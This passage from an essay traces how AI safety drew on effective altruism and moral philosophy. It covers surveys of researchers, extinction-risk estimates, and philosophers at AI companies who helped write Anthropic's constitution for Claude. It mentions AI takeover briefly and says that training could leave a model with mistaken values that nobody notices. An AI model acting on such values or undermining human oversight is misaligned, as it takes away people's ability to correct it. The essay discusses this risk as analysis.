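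A risk of 10% in one year is a thousand times the annual risk in Lewis's model. If a billion dollars could still remove a hundredth of that risk, and if a takeover killed everyone, the cost of saving a year of life would fall to about $9, and work on AI would beat bed nets on a strictly person-affecting view. Both conditions are doubtful, and Christiano says only that many people would probably die. But someone who believes anything close to his forecast does not, in practice, need to count the 10¹⁶ future lives to favor work on AI.

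### How people came to the field

Three famous researchers are a poor guide to the thousands of people who now work on AI safety, and the evidence about the rest is patchy. Many of them did come to the field through the philosophers or the rationalists. Eleven safety researchers interviewed about their careers all knew effective altruist or rationalist ideas, and most were active in one of the two communities. Three said that *Superintelligence* had helped to persuade them. Dan Hendrycks, who later ran the Center for AI Safety, had been inspired at school by *The Limits of Morality*, Shelly Kagan's defence of a very demanding ethics. Scott Emmons read Singer's *Practical Ethics* for a college course, became interested in utilitarianism, and then read Bostrom. Justin Shovelain came by the transhumanists' route instead, reading Yudkowsky on the SL4 mailing list in about 2003.

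Larger surveys mostly drew on the same circles. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people about how they had come to work on longtermist priorities. It chose people who did this work and had been influenced by effective altruism or something like it, so the survey can be used to describe that route into the work but not to estimate what share of AI safety researchers took it.

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists who did not work on alignment. It recruited them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so it missed anyone in the field who reads neither. The two groups who responded differed more than their shared history suggests. The effective altruists scored considerably higher on the survey's measure of compassion, and the researchers leaned more towards liberty. About 80% of the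 effective altruists called themselves progressive, compared with 55% of the researchers.

The effective altruists also rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, but predicted that the others would put AI first. On balance, they viewed the movement's turn to longtermism slightly negatively. In 2020, by contrast, 68.5% of effective altruists agreed with a statement of longtermism and 17.7% disagreed. Someone can accept the principle and still think that fighting malaria is a better use of money, which would be consistent with Thorstad's calculations.

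Outside these communities the worry is common but milder. In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and their median answer was a 5% chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. Most of the respondents had no connection with Oxford, but the survey followed one that Katja Grace of AI Impacts had run in 2016 with researchers at Bostrom's institute there. Few of the respondents would have put a number on extinction if they had not been asked.

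A smaller survey, of 111 AI experts, found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. So people can be concerned without knowing Bostrom's vocabulary. But the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may look for the arguments, and a single survey can't distinguish the two.

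None of these surveys asked respondents whether they would still do the work if they stopped believing that future people count, which would show how much the field depends on the ethics. The answers might well have changed over time. In 2012 somebody who worked on AI safety was giving up a career for a danger that looked decades away, and the number of people who might live in the future was one of the few arguments for doing so. By 2026 the same person could justify the work by pointing to the behaviour of systems already on sale, so the philosophers may have mattered most in the early years.

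### Philosophers at the AI companies

A few philosophers from this circle now work for AI companies, mostly on what an AI system should value. Moral philosophy therefore also matters to the design of these systems, whether or not the worry about AI depends on it.

Amanda Askell studied at Oxford and then wrote her doctorate at New York University on infinite ethics, the problem of how to compare outcomes that contain infinite amounts of good. Beckstead had run into the same problem and left it unsolved. Askell leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic. In January 2026 the company published a constitution describing how Claude should behave, and she was its main author. Joe Carlsmith, who took his doctorate at Oxford and worked for years at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in late 2025 and wrote substantial parts of the constitution.

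Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks for honesty, good judgement and care for the people Claude deals with. Despite its writers' backgrounds, it doesn't tell Claude to maximise well-being, and it treats the choice between moral theories as unsettled. For now it also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, because training is imperfect and could leave Claude with mistaken values without anyone noticing. This instruction applies Bostrom's point about goals. A utilitarian who was sure of the total view, and sure that the machine had learned it correctly, would have less reason to include it.

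Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind taught political theory at Oxford and published a critical assessment of effective altruism in 2017. In a 2020 paper on AI and values, he argued for finding principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair. He opposed trying to find the true moral theory and build it into a machine, because he thought people disagree too deeply about morality for one group to impose its answer on the rest. The total view, which Parfit himself rejected, would have trouble gaining such broad acceptance.
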